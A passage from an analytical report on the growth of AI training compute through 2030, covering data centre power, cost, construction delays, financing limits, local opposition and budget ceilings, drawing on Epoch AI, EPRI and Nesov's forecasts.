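The extrapolation also gives figures for June 2026, which can already be compared with a real site. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was ahead on every measure, by figures from Epoch AI:

| | Extrapolated to June 2026 | New Carlisle in 2026 | Extrapolated to June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 700,000 | 20 million |
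| Power | 0.6 GW | 1.1 GW | 9 GW |
| Cost | $14 billion | $35 billion | $200 billion |

New Carlisle's cost includes buildings and other facilities, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts at about $10 billion per gigawatt. That would leave $24 billion for the hardware, still well above the extrapolation.

Growth since 2024 has been faster than the six-year trend. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate uses only ten record-holders, and the data are consistent with growth of anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean the record had grown only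 about 2.2-fold a year from July 2026.

The electrical power used by the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If it kept growing at that rate for four years from New Carlisle's 1.1 GW, the largest site of 2030 would need about 31 GW, more than four times the capacity of the largest American power plant. Long before then, companies would have to divide their largest training runs among several sites.

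The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry, published a forecast for individual training runs. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the largest runs will each need more than 4 GW by 2030. Its assumptions allow for much more. Training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, while efficiency improves by 33% to 52% and runs get 10% to 20% longer. With the middle of each range, power grows by

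4.2 / (1.42 × 1.15) = 2.6 times a year

and the 150 megawatts of the largest run in 2025 becomes about 17 GW in 2030. EPRI expected AI data centres in the United States to grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW over the same period, so a single run of that size would use a third of the country's AI capacity.

In all of these forecasts, the largest runs of 2030 will need several gigawatts, but the forecasts are not independent. Epoch AI prepared the charts for EPRI, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had four authors, three of whom were affiliated with Epoch AI.

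### Larger sites take longer to build

A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but it cannot get a million without a new data centre. In a 2025 newsletter, Epoch AI estimated how long companies have to wait as their total investment in compute grows:

| Investment in compute | What the company has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
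| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a chipmaker build a new factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the delay. Because the delay lengthens at every step, it slows growth, whereas a constant delay would only postpone it. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase at once, so they pay for one step, see how much the resulting models earn and then decide on the next. If each step takes longer, they wait longer for that evidence. OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025, and at its recent growth rate would reach a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030. With longer delays, Epoch AI expected it to reach that level around 2035.

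Companies have sometimes built data centres much faster than this. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) later found that gigawatt-scale ones can take two years or less to build. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, or use a larger share of their existing chips for training for a year or two.

The slowdown had not reached the leading companies by late 2026. The newsletter assumed that OpenAI's compute investment would grow 2.2-fold a year before any delays. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Investors have evidently been willing to pay for the next expansion before seeing all the returns from the last one. The argument for a slowdown is stronger for chip factories, which take years to build however much customers offer for the chips.

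### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Longer construction times slow growth gradually. Vladimir Nesov expects a sharper change when companies can no longer raise their budgets. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) compares the systems used to train leading models:

| Year | System | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10^18 | |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
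| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips, for OpenAI | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22 billion to $28 billion |

Computing power grew about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Between the last two systems, cost grew 2.35-fold a year and computing power per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year. If cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure just about plausible, but he thinks nobody will pay the 2030 figure unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

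If budgets then stop growing, only the 1.4-fold improvement in hardware remains. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. The next 2,000-fold increase would take

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

which is until about 2050.

Nesov also expects data to run short sooner than Epoch AI did. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This saves compute, but such models learn best from more text. Nesov estimates that a model using one weight in 32 might need 240 tokens per active weight instead of the usual 20. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would then need about 2,800 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as at the usual ratio. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but further repetition helps less. Nesov suggests they would probably turn to video or reasoning training, though in 2025 he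 doubted that reasoning training could teach models many new abilities.

One commenter on the essay argued that the slowdown would be milder, expecting chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year after the boom and performance per unit of chip area 1.2-fold, for total growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Such growth requires chips to get cheaper to make or buyers to keep spending more. Chipmakers could cut their profit margins, but Nesov calculated that even removing them would lower the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three years.

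Nesov's forecast for 2026 has held up well. In June, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have a million H100-equivalents by November, close to the figure in the table. His dates for the slowdown are less certain because they depend on how much investors will pay, and AI companies' revenue has grown quickly since he wrote.

### Financing and local opposition

Until recently, the largest cloud companies could pay for data centres out of profits from their other businesses. But in June 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so growth depends more on lenders and investors.

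Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. By that estimate, the 9 GW system of 2030 would cost up to $450 billion. At New Carlisle's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt, the system would cost about $290 billion, which matches the total in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* once buildings are included. The Information also describes capital as the main bottleneck in building data centres.

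In 2026, customers were offering to buy more chips than manufacturers could make, which supports Epoch AI's view that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Lenders could still become more cautious if AI revenue stopped growing, and construction would then slow within a year or two.

Local residents can also delay or stop a project. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

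Data centres probably have more support in towns that held no vote, since people are more likely to organize a vote where a project is unpopular. Developers can build there or abroad. OpenAI's partners, for example, plan a site with 2 million H100-equivalents in the United Arab Emirates by 2028. But large sites need a lot of power, and Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the head of America's largest utility thought it would be hard to find anywhere suitable for 5 GW. If many places with enough power refuse data centres, companies will have to build smaller sites or wait longer for new power lines.

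### The budget ceiling

If compute per dollar grows 1.32-fold a year, higher spending has to account for the rest of the growth in supply. The table starts from $700 billion a year, about what the largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026:

| Yearly growth in new computing power | Growth over four years | Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 39× | 1.9× | $9 trillion |
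| 1.5× | 5× | 1.14× | $1.2 trillion |

To sustain recent growth until 2030, companies would need to spend about 8% of the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion. Growth of 1.5-fold would require much less money but leave researchers with about an eighth as much new computing power in 2030.

Budgets cannot keep growing as fast as OpenAI's has. If spending of $700 billion tripled every year, after five years it would reach

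$700 billion × 3^5 = $170 trillion

which is more than the whole world produces in a year. Slower growth only postpones the problem:

| Yearly growth in spending | Reaches 10% of world output | Reaches all of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 2× | 4.1 years | 7.4 years |
| 1.5× | 7.0 years | 12.7 years |

Even the 10% in the middle column would be extraordinary for one industry. The starting figure may also be too low, since Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

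Once spending reaches a stable share of the economy, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. If the economy grows 5% a year, including inflation, and hardware improves 32% a year, the computing power added each year grows about 1.4-fold. Growth in the total stock slows more gradually. If the computing power added each year had been growing 2.5-fold and suddenly slowed to 1.4-fold, the stock would grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, assuming that companies kept all their old chips.

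AI itself could raise the limit on spending. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that investors could justify spending trillions on systems able to do a substantial part of that work. If those systems also made the economy grow much faster, budgets could keep rising for longer, though their growth would eventually have to slow to the economy's new rate.

### New chips, more factories and data centres in orbit

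A better chip design would let each dollar buy more compute. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI hardware, or about 14 years of progress at 32% a year. A new chip that suddenly offered ten times as much computation per dollar would deliver eight years of that progress at once. A developer whose demand quadruples every year would use up the gain in 20 months, while a researcher with a fixed budget would benefit for much longer.

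More chip factories would help mainly by ending the shortage, since customers would still have to pay for every chip. But greater supply could also force chipmakers to accept lower profits. If the cost of a training system fell by the full 60% in Nesov's calculation, the same budget would buy two and a half times as much compute. That gain could happen only once, and fourfold annual growth in demand would absorb it in eight months.

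Data centres in orbit could run on almost constant sunlight without needing land, a grid connection or the approval of local voters, but they would still need chips from the same factories as data centres on Earth. Epoch AI estimated that power would cost 40% as much as the chips by 2030. If so, free power would let a company buy 1.4 times as many chips for the same money, a gain equal to a little over a year of hardware progress.

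Launching and cooling the equipment would use up some or all of that saving. With no air or water to carry heat away, an orbital data centre has to radiate it. A panel at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a 1 GW data centre would need more than a square kilometre of panels. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, does not expect chips in space to matter this decade, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a secondhand summary of an interview. Patel also thinks the United States can add enough power on the ground, and expects chips and memory to be the tighter limits by 2030.
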